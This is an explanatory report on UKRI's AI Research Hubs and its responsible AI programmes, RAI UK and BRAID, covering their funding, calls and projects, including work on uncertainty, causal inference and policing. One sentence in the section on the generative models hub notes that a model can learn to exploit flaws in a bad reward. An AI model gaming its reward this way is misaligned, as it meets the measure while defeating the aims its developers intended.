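# UKRI's AI Research Hubs and Its Responsible AI Programmes

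## What are the AI Research Hubs, and why did UKRI fund them separately from responsible AI?

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) is the UK's main public funder of research. It contains seven research councils for different disciplines, along with Research England, which funds universities in England, and Innovate UK, which funds business innovation. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) sponsors UKRI. Ministers set UKRI's budget and broad priorities, while UKRI and its panels of outside experts choose individual grants. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) covers fields such as computer science and mathematics, and the Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC) covers subjects such as philosophy, history and design.

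In February 2024 EPSRC announced nine AI Research Hubs with £80 million of funding. A hub is a research centre spread over several universities, usually led by one of them, that works on a single theme for five years. The hubs develop AI methods and apply AI in fields such as chemistry, electronics and healthcare. UKRI also funds work on responsible AI, which means developing and using AI in ways that address ethical concerns and reduce the risk of harm. Most of that work is part of two other programmes, Responsible AI UK (RAI UK), a consortium under the University of Southampton, and AHRC's Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID). The split comes from a plan that EPSRC showed applicants more than a year before it announced the hubs.

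### The investment model of December 2022

EPSRC led a review of British AI research in 2019 with people from more than 300 organisations, according to UKRI's *Artificial intelligence and robotics theme*. In 2022 it issued a strategic delivery plan for 2022 to 2025, which included the hubs (EPSRC, 2022). The calls for bids opened on 22 November 2022, and on 2 December EPSRC staff explained the scheme to prospective applicants at a town hall meeting (EPSRC, 2022).

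The scheme had three lines of work. "New AI Capabilities" meant next-generation methods, including AI that works with small, sparse or scattered data. "Challenge/Mission AI" meant applying AI to health, net zero, security, government and science. "Innovation, Adoption and Diffusion" meant getting AI into British firms. EPSRC kept "Responsible Trustworthy AI" and "Connectivity across the AI ecosystem" as separate elements, and added another for skills, data and infrastructure. The responsible AI element covered the technical and social research needed to make AI trustworthy, the study of AI's effects on society, and research to inform regulation and standards.

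EPSRC's definitions suggest where each planned investment belonged. Hubs on foundational AI and on real data fit "New AI Capabilities". Hubs on science and engineering, along with the planned programmes on health and net zero, fit "Challenge/Mission AI", whose definition includes AI for science. Innovate UK's AI programme covered adoption. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, was to connect everybody, and doctoral centres and fellowships supplied the people. Two investments matched the responsible AI element. One was "Trustworthy, Responsible AI", which had no funding figure yet. The other was "Enabling a Responsible AI Ecosystem", which became BRAID, an £8.5 million AHRC programme on AI ethics and regulation with the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies the social effects of data and AI.

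The hubs received about £80 million, more than nine times the £8.5 million for responsible AI. The eventual gap was smaller because RAI UK later received £30.7 million.

EPSRC's slides contain no explicit argument for keeping the hubs and the responsible AI work apart. Funding was probably a large part of the reason. EPSRC had the hubs in its own delivery plan and could open the calls straight away, whereas the £8.5 million belonged to a different council. EPSRC mentioned the larger responsible AI investment at the end of the meeting, alongside health and net zero, when it listed opportunities with "additional hypothecated funding", meaning money earmarked for a stated purpose. Elsewhere in the slides, EPSRC marked its hypothecated funds as still awaiting approval of a business case. So in November 2022 it could invite bids for hubs but, as far as one can tell, not yet for a national responsible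 AI programme.

There was also a good reason to fund the two separately, although it has to be inferred from the funding model. Research on how to regulate AI, or on how AI affects workplaces and schools, is useful to every field, so it doesn't fit well in a hub focused on chemistry. Separation could lead hub researchers to treat ethics as someone else's responsibility, and EPSRC tried to prevent this by telling applicants that every hub would need a focus on responsible and trustworthy development.

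UKRI separated the hubs from responsible AI more by programme than by institution. UKRI currently says that a single AI and robotics team at EPSRC is responsible for both the hubs and RAI UK, with a different portfolio manager for each. Of the three, only BRAID is in another council.

### Two calls and what they asked for

EPSRC ran two funding calls on the same timetable. In both, it offered to pay 80 per cent of a project's full economic cost, which includes university overheads. The rest had to come from other sources.

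UKRI's *Mathematical and computational foundations of artificial intelligence* offered up to £20 million for up to three hubs, at £6 million to £8 million each. Applicants had to address the theoretical problems underlying AI, the "how" and "why" of modern systems. EPSRC set no further priorities but gave examples, including measuring uncertainty, building cause and effect into models, algorithmic bias, and weaknesses in interpretability and robustness. It ruled out bids that would only apply current methods to a new area.

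UKRI's *Artificial intelligence hubs for real data and for scientific and engineering research* offered up to £60 million for up to six hubs, in two streams. Each hub could cost up to £12 million in full, which puts EPSRC's share at no more than £9.6 million. Bidders in the real data stream had to choose at least one of four problems:

- quantifying uncertainty
- real-time and dynamic data
- complex data, such as records that are noisy, sparse or held in many places
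- hybrid AI

They also had to show their techniques working on a real data set, with a partner, before the funding ended. In the science and engineering stream, a hub had to develop new AI and change how a discipline does its research. AI specialists and scientists had to design the programme together. EPSRC gave chemistry, engineering, materials and physics as examples of disciplines.

The two calls shared most of their other terms. Funding ran for 60 months. Hubs had to start by 1 February 2024, and EPSRC would allow almost no extensions. Each hub needed an academic director, a full-time manager and an independent advisory board that included a UKRI representative. The money could pay for postdoctoral researchers but not PhD studentships. Each hub had to set objectives and performance indicators within six months of starting, after which its leaders would report to EPSRC twice a year. EPSRC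 also expected hubs to take on partners from outside the original bid and move money towards new problems during the grant. In the larger call, they could request a flexible fund of up to £1 million for this.

The call's terms were those of a programme to build research capacity. EPSRC gave most weight to the quality of the research, the strength of the team and its partners, and the fit with the call. National importance came next, by which it meant world-leading research, help with the country's social challenges and future economic success. EPSRC treated plans for responsible innovation as one part of quality.

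Outline bids closed on 9 February 2023. EPSRC then invited 31 teams to submit full proposals by 8 June and published a summary of each bid so that other researchers could find a team to join. UKRI's later publicity groups the real data hubs and the science and engineering hubs together as "six", but the bid lists show which stream each winner came through. EPSRC's *Mathematical and Computational Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists eight bids, three of which won. EPSRC's *Artificial Intelligence Hubs for Real Data* (2023) lists eleven, including four winners, and EPSRC's *Artificial Intelligence hubs for Scientific and Engineering Research* (2023) lists twelve, including two winners.

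| Hub | Lead university | Subject | Stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProbAI | Lancaster | Building probability and measures of uncertainty into AI methods | Foundations |
| Erlangen AI Hub | Oxford | Geometry, topology and probability as a basis for AI | Foundations |
| INFORMED-AI | Bristol | Information theory for systems of many interacting AI agents | Foundations |
| AI for Collective Intelligence (AI4CI) | Bristol | Learning from live data about whole populations, as in pandemics, cities and finance | Real data |
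| Causality in Healthcare AI (CHAI) | Edinburgh | AI that works out causes, to predict the effects of treatment | Real data |
| AI Hub in Generative Models | University College London | Models that generate text, images and other data | Real data |
| National Edge AI Hub | Newcastle | Protecting AI that runs close to where the data arise, on sensors and local devices | Real data |
| AIchemy | Liverpool and Imperial College London | AI and robotics for chemical discovery | Science and engineering |
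| APRIL | Edinburgh | AI tools for electronics, from new materials to chip design | Science and engineering |

EPSRC funded nine hubs, one more than it had first planned. At the town hall it was still quoting a promise of up to eight hubs for £80 million, although the two calls already added up to nine for the same sum. Erlangen AI Hub's *EPSRC AI hubs* lists four universities in INFORMED-AI, twelve in the National Edge AI Hub, and Imperial College London in seven of the nine hubs. Figures for single hubs need some care. The £12 million in Imperial College London's *Imperial and Liverpool to lead UK's flagship £12m AI for Chemistry Hub* matches the call's ceiling on full cost, so EPSRC's own contribution is probably nearer £9.6 million.

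### The announcement of February 2024

The public heard about the hubs on 6 February 2024, five days after the last permitted start date. The same day, DSIT published its response to the consultation on its March 2023 white paper on AI regulation. The white paper had proposed leaving AI to Britain's existing regulators, such as those for medicines, finance and data protection, and giving them five common principles to apply.

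Ministers presented the hubs as part of a wider AI funding package. In *Publication of AI Regulation White Paper Consultation Response*, a letter to MPs, Donelan (2024), then the Secretary of State for Science, promised to "support AI regulation and innovation with over £100 million of funding". She listed £10 million for regulators, £9 million for a research partnership with the United States, £80 million for the hubs, and some other UKRI schemes. The UK government's *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership* added £2 million for BRAID projects and £19 million for 21 business projects on trusted and responsible AI. Of the roughly £120 million total, two thirds is for the hubs and about a twelfth is for regulators, so a headline about £100 million for "regulation and innovation" gives a poor idea of how the money is divided.

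UKRI's *£100m boost in AI research will propel transformative innovations* has a similar figure in its title, but the total is made up of different items. It lists the hubs, the American partnership, £2 million for BRAID and a further £7.6 million to extend BRAID. These add up to £98.6 million and include no money for regulators.

The government response is worded more carefully than the publicity. In the executive summary of *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), DSIT said the £100 million was to "help realise new AI innovations and support regulators' technical capabilities". These are two purposes, and they need not apply to the same money. The body of the document treats them separately. DSIT discussed the £10 million where it explained how regulators would gain expertise. It also recorded there that UKRI had committed to improving links between regulators and the research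 UKRI funds, and gave as examples RAI UK, an older programme on autonomous systems, the doctoral centres and the Alan Turing Institute. The examples do not include the hubs, though DSIT did not present the list as complete. The BRAID money appears in a section on tackling specific risks.

DSIT brought in the hubs under a different argument, that regulation needs "a wider ecosystem that champions the industry" around it. The same paragraph covers public supercomputers and Microsoft's plan to spend £2.5 billion on data centres in Britain. Nobody would call a data centre a regulatory measure, and on DSIT's own arrangement the hubs belong in that company. (The response also describes an "AI and Digital Hub". That is an advice service for businesses, run by four regulators, and has no connection with the nine research hubs.)

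The white paper also came too late to be the reason for the hubs. EPSRC opened the hub calls in November 2022, about four months before the white paper, and had included the £80 million in its plans even earlier. Viscount Camrose, then minister for AI, said in UKRI's announcement that the investment was "only possible as a result of our pro-innovation approach to AI". If he meant the approach in the white paper, his claim is hard to reconcile with these dates.

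The chronology is limited evidence, though. The government had already published a paper on its approach to AI regulation in July 2022, so people at EPSRC and in the universities knew roughly what was coming. One of the 31 invited teams, with a bid on the mathematics of stable and trustworthy AI, quoted that paper's principles on safety, security and transparency as a reason to fund its work. EPSRC also chose the winners after the white paper came out, so it could have favoured bids that would help regulators. There is little sign that it did. The team that quoted the government's principles was not among the nine winners, and the assessment criteria gave no credit for usefulness to a regulator. The four real data problems in the final call were the same ones EPSRC had presented in December 2022. The calls bring in regulators only in connection with whether a hub's own work might raise issues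 under the National Security and Investment Act, which lets ministers block deals on security grounds.

A regulator might still make good use of the hubs' research. A medicines regulator, for example, has an interest in methods for measuring the uncertainty in a diagnostic system's results. This benefit would depend on what the hubs study and whether anyone applies the results to regulation. EPSRC designed and paid for the hubs as a research investment, and ministers later announced them alongside a regulatory policy.

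## What do Responsible AI UK and BRAID do that the hubs do not?

Hub researchers mostly start from a method or a scientific problem, whereas RAI UK and BRAID start from places where people already use AI or soon will, such as hospitals, courts, schools and theatres, and study how it affects the people there. Both also give grants to other researchers. Developing new AI is not the main aim of either programme, although RAI UK funds a fair amount of it.

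### The origins of Responsible AI UK

RAI UK follows an earlier UKRI programme, Trustworthy Autonomous Systems, which studied how robots, vehicles and other machines that act without direct human control could earn people's trust. Southampton also led that programme's central hub.

UKRI was ready to fund a successor sooner than EPSRC's town hall slides suggest. The University of Cambridge's *Responsible and trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2022), which notified the university's researchers of the call, is dated 1 December 2022, nine days after the hub calls opened. So a wait for funding approval can explain very little of the split between the hubs and responsible AI. The choice of funders probably explains more. EPSRC ran the hub calls, but it issued this one jointly with AHRC, the Economic and Social Research Council and Innovate UK. The four funders had £31.2 million and wanted a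 single leadership team to build a community across disciplines from May 2023 to March 2028. In an equality assessment for the call, UKRI gave the purpose, without mentioning harm, as advancing responsible and trustworthy AI "to maximise societal and economic benefit".

A consortium led by Gopal Ramchurn, a professor of AI at Southampton, won the competition. The University of Southampton's *UK plans to become AI powerhouse with £31million investment* announced the award on 14 June 2023. According to UKRI's *£54m to develop secure AI that can help solve major challenges*, the consortium was to fund research across disciplines, bring academics and businesses together, train the public and industry, and give policymakers evidence for future regulation. EPSRC gave the hubs no comparable duty towards regulators.

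UKRI added another £4 million in 2024. UKRI's *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances* lists £650,000 of this for a study of how responsible AI could raise productivity and £750,000 for a project called Public Voices in AI. The rest was to support RAI UK's largest research projects.

### How Responsible AI UK passes the money on

By January 2026 the programme had put over £17 million of its £35 million into projects, according to RAI UK (2026). The rest presumably covers the leadership team, its own postdoctoral researchers, events and future projects.

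The largest grants go to three "keystone" projects, which share £10.5 million. In the call for bids, UKRI's *Responsible AI UK keystone projects*, RAI UK offered £2 million to £3.5 million per project and expected to make three to five awards. It chose three, all at or near the maximum. It required each team to include both technical and non-technical disciplines and ruled out bids that were "too focused on applied research". RAI UK noted that the government had recently drawn attention to longer-term AI safety, but that "short to medium term risks remain outstanding". All three winners work on those nearer risks. One of them, PROBabLE Futures, studies uncertain AI outputs in policing and the courts.

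Other streams are much smaller. International partnership grants pay for work such as a network on responsible AI with Chile's national AI centre. Impact accelerator grants help put existing research into use. A team at Bangor University used one to complete a technical standard for AI that imitates empathy, which the engineering body IEEE published in 2024. RAI UK's *RAi Annual Report 2023-24* (2024) records six grants for skills projects. One project produced eight free courses on AI for lawyers and for people who represent themselves in court, and the courses had more than 56,000 views by late 2025. In January 2026 RAI UK awarded 11 collaboration grants, worth less than £200,000 in total, on topics such as AI note-taking in hospitals and the gender pay gap.

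Public Voices in AI, funded by RAI UK, reviewed more than 300 studies of public attitudes and surveyed over 4,000 AI researchers. It then gave up to £195,000 to four projects run by or with groups such as asylum seekers and platform workers (people who find jobs through apps). These groups would be hard to reach through an ordinary EPSRC call, which is open only to research organisations. This is probably the clearest example of something RAI UK can do that a hub can't easily do.

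RAI UK also supports commercial work. It has funded three enterprise fellowships for academics who want to sell a product, including a tool to predict dementia and software to reduce waste in banana processing. It also funds a start-up programme. Its idea of responsible AI therefore includes getting more AI into use, as long as people do it carefully.

### AdSoLve: testing language models for medicine and law

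AdSoLve, led by Maria Liakata of Queen Mary University of London, is a keystone project about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The university's *Queen Mary project aims to tackle risks of ChatGPT-like systems in healthcare* (2024) puts the grant at £4.38 million, while UKRI puts it at about £3.5 million. The two figures agree if the first is the full cost, since UKRI pays 80 per cent of that.

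RAI UK's *AdSoLve* project starts from the premise that common tests of language models reveal little about how well they would work in a clinic or a law firm. It gives the example of GPT-4, which did very well on questions from the American medical licensing exam. A multiple-choice question supplies the relevant facts and a short list of answers, whereas a doctor who monitors a patient over months has to notice what has changed and in what order. The team judged that language models were poor at this kind of reasoning about time.

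AdSoLve's researchers first turn laws, guidance and ethical principles into requirements, such as privacy, factual accuracy or the ability to explain an answer, for a particular use. They then hold workshops with clinicians, lawyers and other users to build tasks and measures that test whether a system meets each requirement. The test cases include summaries of therapy sessions, chatbots that help people manage their mental health, cancer diagnosis and legal support. Finally, the team develops new machine learning methods to fix the weaknesses it finds.

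That last stage looks a lot like hub research. AdSoLve's 2026 papers cover understanding long videos, diagnosing blood vessel disease with language models, and "activation steering", which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal signals. Some of this work makes AI more capable, and better reasoning about time would help a chatbot in any field. AdSoLve differs from a hub mainly in how it chooses its problems, which come from the needs of doctors and lawyers and the rules that bind them.

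The most striking result is also the least well supported. RAI UK's second annual report (2025) states that three NHS trusts piloted an AdSoLve toolkit, with a 15 per cent reduction in "identified demographic bias" in diagnostic tools and a 20 per cent rise in clinicians' confidence in AI output. It gives no method, sample size or reference for either figure. Identified bias can fall because a tool has become fairer or because testers missed more of the bias. Greater confidence is an improvement only if the tools are reliable, since trusting a faulty system too much is a familiar danger in medicine. Without a published account of the pilot, neither figure is strong evidence that the toolkit worked.

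### PHAWM: audits by people who do not build AI

The third keystone project, Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies (PHAWM), has firmer evidence behind it, though on a small scale. Simone Stumpf of the University of Glasgow leads its team of more than 30 researchers at seven universities. AI auditors are usually experts, who may know little about the lives of the people affected. The researchers want to give patients, parents, teachers and other outsiders a way to audit AI systems too.

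*Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI* (Di Campli San Vito, Fringi and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops in which 17 people with no expertise in AI examined two real systems. NHS Scotland uses the first, SPARRA, to predict which patients are likely to need hospital treatment in the next year. The second, the School Attachment Monitor, is a Glasgow prototype that analyses young children's speech to help psychologists understand the children's bonds with parents and carers. The researchers asked participants to identify each system's possible effects, decide how to measure them, and suggest what tools an auditor would need.

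Participants found the first task easy. They sometimes raised problems that the developers did not seem to have considered, according to the University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications*. They struggled with measurement until the researchers gave them step-by-step prompts and examples. They also wanted the design to let them record good effects as well as bad ones, and they disliked having to mark each aspect of a system as a pass or a fail. They felt some effects needed a third option.

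Seventeen volunteers can show that the idea is workable and expose faults in the design, but not that such an audit catches more than an expert would. Glasgow describes no parallel expert audit that would allow a comparison.

The team has since released its software. University of Glasgow's *Research project launches free tool to make AI safer and more trustworthy* (2026) describes an audit in four stages:

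1. The organisation that starts the audit describes its AI system in plain language.
2. It invites users and people whom the system's decisions will affect.
3. Each participant identifies possible effects, chooses measures for them and decides whether the system passes.
4. The organisation collects the results and draws up a plan of action.

The pass or fail grade that the workshop participants disliked is still there. A larger weakness is that the audited organisation picks the participants and decides what to do about their findings, so a company could run an audit and ignore it. The team is working on certification, which might make the findings harder to ignore if regulators or buyers asked for it. Glasgow called the February 2026 release the project's first public outcome, but RAI UK had reported a first version, with open code, by October 2025. PHAWM researchers are also trying the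 approach on other kinds of system. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026) applies participatory auditing to the ranking of search results.

### What Responsible AI UK's output figures can show

In its 2025 annual report, RAI UK counts 157 publications, 36 influences on policy, 103 collaborations and 432 engagement activities. The numbers come from Researchfish, an online system in which British grant holders record their own results for funders. They are good evidence that people in the programme are busy and talk to many organisations, but weak evidence that AI in Britain has become safer or fairer, because researchers decide what to enter and nobody compares the outcome with what would have happened without the grant.

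"Influence on policy" is an especially loose category. In Researchfish it can cover a response to a government consultation or a seat on an advisory committee, whether or not the government changed anything. Publications are easier to check, but it isn't always clear how much the programme contributed to them. RAI UK's public list includes a medical reporting guideline from 2022, before the consortium existed, and a review of pain after robotic urological surgery, probably because one of the programme's leaders is a robotic surgeon. These papers may not be among the 157, but their inclusion on the list shows how broadly the programme defines its output. The annual report gives two figures for further funding that the programme's researchers have won, an estimate of at least £3 million and a Researchfish total of £1.9 million.

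Specific results are more informative than the totals. A team at Edinburgh sent a handbook on teaching about AI to every secondary school in Scotland in August 2025. Researchers under Karen Yeung at Birmingham helped draft European technical standards for AI and secured wording on fundamental rights, which will matter if it stays in the published standards. A Sheffield Hallam team wrote guidance on accountability for police use of AI. Five forces were reviewing it in 2025, which falls short of adoption but is a result an outsider could follow up.

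### BRAID: the arts and humanities in responsible AI

BRAID has less money than RAI UK and a more unusual purpose. Ewa Luger and Shannon Vallor direct it at the University of Edinburgh, with the Ada Lovelace Institute and the BBC's research department as partners. UKRI's *Bridging responsible AI divides (BRAID)* lists four aims: to learn from the first wave of responsible AI work, bring the arts and humanities into the centre of the field, widen access to responsible AI in practice, and encourage public conversations about a positive vision for AI, "not just harm reduction". The last aim takes BRAID well outside safety work as most AI researchers understand it, because someone who asks what kind of AI would make life better may conclude that a perfectly safe system isn't worth having.

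AHRC's programme began modestly in 2022, when UKRI's *Becoming the programme director for Enabling a Responsible AI Ecosystem* offered £3.5 million over three years for a director and team. AHRC set aside more money for about 20 fellowships and five "demonstrators". The demonstrators were meant to place ethics researchers in technical teams on larger projects funded by another part of UKRI or another agency, and a hub would have been an obvious place to try this.

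By 2024 AHRC no longer required applicants to join a technical project. In UKRI's *BRAID Responsible AI Demonstrators*, it asked for free-standing projects, each with a full cost of up to £1.1 million and at least two partners from outside universities. Most of the core team had to come from the arts and humanities, which for AHRC include law and design. AHRC funded three demonstrators instead of five. The new rules gave humanities researchers more control over their questions but removed a direct route into the laboratories where people build AI.

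One of the three, led by the University of Nottingham, uses quite different methods from a hub's to study responsible AI in making, archiving, conserving and re-staging works of art. Goldsmiths' *Computing researchers partners on responsible AI demonstrator projects* describes computing professor Marco Gillies's part of the project, which he is carrying out with disabled dancers. Virtual reality and motion capture systems are often designed for a standard body, so they can exclude people whose bodies differ. The dancers and technologists make interactive performances together and use the experience to criticise the equipment and inform new designs. They are also working out how to support dancers with the emotional strain the work may cause.

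An engineer might treat the same fault as a gap in the training data and measure the error for each type of body. This project uses the dancers' experience as its main evidence, which can reveal problems that nobody had thought to measure but gives a manufacturer less to test against. Goldsmiths reports methods but no findings, and the three-year project runs until early 2028. The other demonstrators deal with fairness in live music and AI's environmental effects.

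BRAID's other projects are mostly smaller. Ten scoping studies shared £2.2 million and ran for six months from February 2024. They examined what responsible AI means in fields such as education, policing and the creative industries, and produced early research and recommendations. BRAID has also awarded 25 fellowships, each pairing a researcher with an outside organisation such as Microsoft, the BBC or the schools inspectorate Ofsted. Carter reported in *New £2.4m initiative to pair researchers and firms for responsible AI* that the first 17 cost £2.4 million. Seven more came through a partnership with the British Academy. In 2025 AHRC funded seven projects with American researchers, and BRAID exhibited seven new artworks about AI at the Edinburgh festivals.

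BRAID overlaps somewhat with RAI UK, which also has projects on music and art. But RAI UK usually produces something a hospital, police force or company can use, such as a test, a checklist or a course. BRAID's researchers more often offer an interpretation or a relationship with an organisation, and they address the general public and cultural bodies as well as policymakers. This makes BRAID harder to evaluate, and its published totals of fellowships and projects are even weaker evidence of its effects than RAI UK's figures.

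### The sums side by side

| Programme | UKRI funding | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Nine AI Research Hubs | £80 million | February 2024 to early 2029 |
| RAI UK | £35 million | May 2023 to March 2028 |
| BRAID | £15.9 million | Late 2022 to late 2028 or May 2029 |

On these figures, the hubs have about £1.60 for every £1 in the two responsible AI programmes, but the ratio is only a rough guide.

Some of the dates are uncertain. UKRI has described RAI UK as a four-year programme, but the call allowed almost five years and the keystone projects run to March 2028. UKRI says BRAID ends in May 2029, while *Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID)*, from Design Informatics, the Edinburgh institute involved in the programme, gives 30 November 2028. Whichever dates are used, the hubs get about 1.4 to 1.7 times as much per year as the other two programmes combined, at £16 million compared with £9.5 million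 to £11.5 million.

The sums may also not all measure the same thing. The 2022 call for RAI UK limited the award to £25 million at 80 per cent of full cost, which implies a full cost of up to £31.2 million. The £31 million in the publicity may therefore include costs that the universities have to cover, although UKRI describes the whole amount as awarded. If it does include them, the hubs' lead would grow to nearly 1.8 to one.

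The biggest problem is that the programmes' labels don't fully describe what they fund. RAI UK funds some work on new machine learning methods and some start-up companies, and the hubs fund some research on uncertainty, security and other topics relevant to trust. Anyone who wanted to know how much UKRI spends on making AI safer would have to go through the projects one at a time.

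## How much work on trust and harm happens inside the hubs, and what links the two sides?

The hubs have two reasons to work on trust and harm. EPSRC requires them to think about ethics, and some of the technical problems they study, such as overconfident predictions, are also reasons to distrust AI.

### What EPSRC asked of the hubs

In both calls, EPSRC required hubs to "embed principles of responsible innovation" throughout their activities, meaning that researchers should keep reflecting on the possible ethical and social effects of their work. It also said hubs should consider bias, privacy, security and ethics "where appropriate", and left them to judge when that was.

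UKRI's call for the real data and science hubs also set more specific duties, as did EPSRC's call for the foundations hubs. The powers in the last column come from the foundations call.

| Subject | Duty on the hub | EPSRC's hold over it |
|---|---|---|
| Equality and diversity | Employ at least one person to lead on it | The hub must write a full plan and record it in grant reports |
| Business | Employ a full-time engagement manager (real data and science hubs only) | Not applicable to the foundations hubs |
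| Performance | Set objectives and indicators within six months | EPSRC can suspend the grant if reported figures are late or unacceptable |
| Trusted research | Embed it throughout | EPSRC can suspend the grant if the hub fails to do so |
| Responsible innovation | Embed it throughout | Reviewers assess the plans before the award |
| Bias, privacy, security and ethics | Consider them "where appropriate" | EPSRC rejects bids that overlook ethical concerns |

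EPSRC reserved the right to stop paying a hub that neglected trusted research, which means protecting research from theft, interference or misuse, especially by hostile states. It wrote no matching condition for responsible innovation. Vagueness can't explain the difference, because "embed trusted research" is just as vague as "embed responsible innovation".

EPSRC had more influence before it made the awards. But plans for responsible innovation counted towards a bid's quality alongside its vision, novelty and methods, so a bid with excellent science and a weak ethics plan could probably still score well. EPSRC's list of contents for the eight-page case for support has no item for responsible innovation.

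None of this proves that the hubs neglect the subject. EPSRC agrees a detailed list of performance measures with each foundations hub at the start, and may have included responsible innovation. "Where appropriate" is also a sensible phrase for a programme this varied. A theorem about the shape of data raises no obvious privacy problem, whereas CHAI works with health data and has to follow privacy law whatever the call required. Nor does employing an equality lead guarantee that a hub becomes more equal. The main difference is that the firmer duties are easier to check, because an outsider can find out whether a hub has filled a post more easily than whether it has embedded a principle.

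There is little evidence about what the hubs do in practice. The ProbAI Hub's *Winter Newsletter* (2025) covers vacancies, fellowships, small grants and events, and mentions neither responsible innovation work nor anyone employed to do it. The hub was recruiting a postdoctoral researcher in numerical analysis and a software engineer. However, the newsletter may not mention all of the hub's staff, and other hubs may do things differently.

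### Research on reliability

The hubs probably contribute more to trustworthy AI through their ordinary research than through these duties. The clearest example is ProbAI, whose bid summary (UKRI, 2023) lists "poor uncertainty quantification" and overconfident predictions among the faults of current AI. An AI system often gives an answer without reliably indicating how likely it is to be wrong. If a system is well calibrated, its confidence matches its accuracy, so about 80 per cent of the predictions it makes with 80 per cent confidence are right. A doctor using such a system could accept the confident results and recheck the doubtful ones.

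Teresa Klatzer at Edinburgh, one of ProbAI's first two doctoral prize fellows, is working on a version of this problem in microscopy. Biologists often have to photograph living cells in very little light, because strong light harms them. The resulting data are noisy, and many different true images could have produced them. Klatzer's approach rests on Bayes' rule:

p(image | data) ∝ p(data | image) × p(image)

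The first term on the right is the probability of recording these data if a given image were the true one, and it comes from the physics of the microscope. The second term, the prior, is how plausible that image was before the measurement. Klatzer plans to get the prior from a diffusion model, the kind of AI behind many image generators. An algorithm then draws many candidate images from the combined distribution. The biologist has some reason to believe a detail if the candidates agree on it, but it may not be real if they differ.

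The method's weak point is its prior, because a diffusion model that learned from ordinary photographs might add the same false detail to every candidate. The method would then assign high confidence to something that isn't there. Klatzer intends to adapt existing models to microscope data, which should help, but the uncertainty estimates will still depend on the quality of the model, as they do in many other fields.

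*Conditioning Gaussian Processes on Almost Anything* (2026), which appears to have had some ProbAI funding, is about Gaussian processes, an older tool for the same purpose. A Gaussian process predicts a quantity, such as the temperature across a region, with a margin of error that grows with distance from the measurements. The textbook formulas are exact only for simple evidence, such as direct readings whose errors follow a bell curve. As its title suggests, the paper is about updating these models on a much wider range of information.

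This work is about capability as well as safety. In Lancaster University's *Lancaster leads on new £9 million mathematics for AI research hub*, ProbAI's director, Paul Fearnhead, looked forward to "new, more powerful AI tools" as well as more reliable methods for safety-critical uses. He expected both from the same mathematics. A system that can estimate its own uncertainty can warn its users, and can also choose better data to learn from and so become more capable.

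CHAI, which according to the University of Edinburgh aims to personalise treatment, deals with a different source of error. Suppose hospital records show that patients on a certain drug die more often. The drug may be dangerous, or doctors may be giving it to the sickest people. A system that only learns patterns could predict deaths accurately in either case and still give bad advice about whom to treat. Causality researchers write P(death | drug) for the death rate among people who happened to take the drug, and P(death | do(drug)) for the rate if doctors gave it to everybody. A doctor choosing a treatment needs the second rate, but records usually supply only the first. Estimating the second from the first requires assumptions about what the records leave out, such as how ill each patient looked on the day.

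The National Edge AI Hub works on security. A roadside camera or heart monitor that runs its own AI lacks the protection of a data centre, and an attacker who corrupts its data can corrupt its decisions. There is a fairly strong case for calling this work harm prevention, because it addresses a specific threat.

The generative models hub at University College London is harder to classify. ResearchConnect's *UKRI Investing £100m in Transformative Innovations in AI Research*, a repost of UKRI's announcement, describes its aim as tools for building "responsible generative models". The hub part-funded *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* (2026). Reward alignment means steering a model towards outputs that score well on a chosen measure, called the reward. This is narrower than "alignment" in AI safety, which usually means getting an AI system to pursue the aims that people intend.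 Reward alignment can make a model safer if the reward measures harmlessness, but the reward can also measure something unrelated to safety, such as how closely a picture fits its caption. Somebody still has to choose the reward, and a model can learn to exploit the flaws in a bad one.

Any total for trust research in the hubs therefore depends heavily on the definition. EPSRC gave ProbAI £8.5 million and could give each of the other three hubs up to £9.6 million, so the four together cost at most £37.3 million. If all of that counted as research on trustworthy AI, the hubs would have more money for it than RAI UK, which has £35 million. But there may be very little to count outside the edge hub if the definition covers only projects whose main purpose is preventing harm. Most of the hubs' work should make AI's outputs more reliable, but it largely leaves aside what happens to people when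 someone acts on a wrong output.

### Uncertain outputs in policing

PROBabLE Futures, one of RAI UK's three large projects, addresses that question in criminal justice. Marion Oswald, a law professor at Northumbria University, leads it.

Officers need to understand and use statistics well, even when the statistics are good, as an invented example shows. Suppose police scan 50,000 faces at a large event and 10 of the people are on a watchlist. The system recognises all 10 but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others, or about 50 people. Officers therefore receive about 60 alerts, of which 10 are right. An officer who has heard that the system is "99.9 per cent accurate" may treat each alert as nearly certain, although its chance of being right is about one in six. Research like ProbAI's could help the system to calculate that probability. Whether the officer sees it, understands it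 and acts sensibly on it is a question for PROBabLE Futures.

The project's first step was to find out which AI tools the police use. *Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales* (Taka, Sevegnani and colleagues, 2025) divides the justice system into eight stages, from community policing to probation, and records which AI tools appear at each. It classifies tools by their input, their output and what they do in between. A transcription tool, for instance, is "Analysis (audio → text)", and one that predicts crime hot spots comes under "Synthesis". The paper draws on public sources and 16 interviews, nine of them with police officers from seven forces. England and Wales have 43 territorial forces, and some people refused to take part or withdrew, so the map has large gaps. The early findings are that the police rely heavily on private suppliers and are increasingly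 interested in large language models.

The classification helps identify chains of tools. Taka and colleagues give the example of one tool that extracts hate speech topics from text and another that uses the results to build profiles of offenders. Suppose, for illustration, that the first is right 70 per cent of the time and the second is right 80 per cent of the time when given correct input. Both steps are then right in only 56 per cent of cases. If the first tool passes on a label without its level of confidence, whoever reads the profile has no way of knowing this.

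Taka and colleagues hope the map will help to reveal "obscured or misinterpreted probabilistic outputs", but for now it is poorly equipped to do so. Each record has fields for a tool's purpose, users, supplier and stage of use, but none for its error rate, its calibration or how it shows uncertainty to the user. Private suppliers may be unwilling to disclose these details, but this is where ProbAI's statisticians could help.

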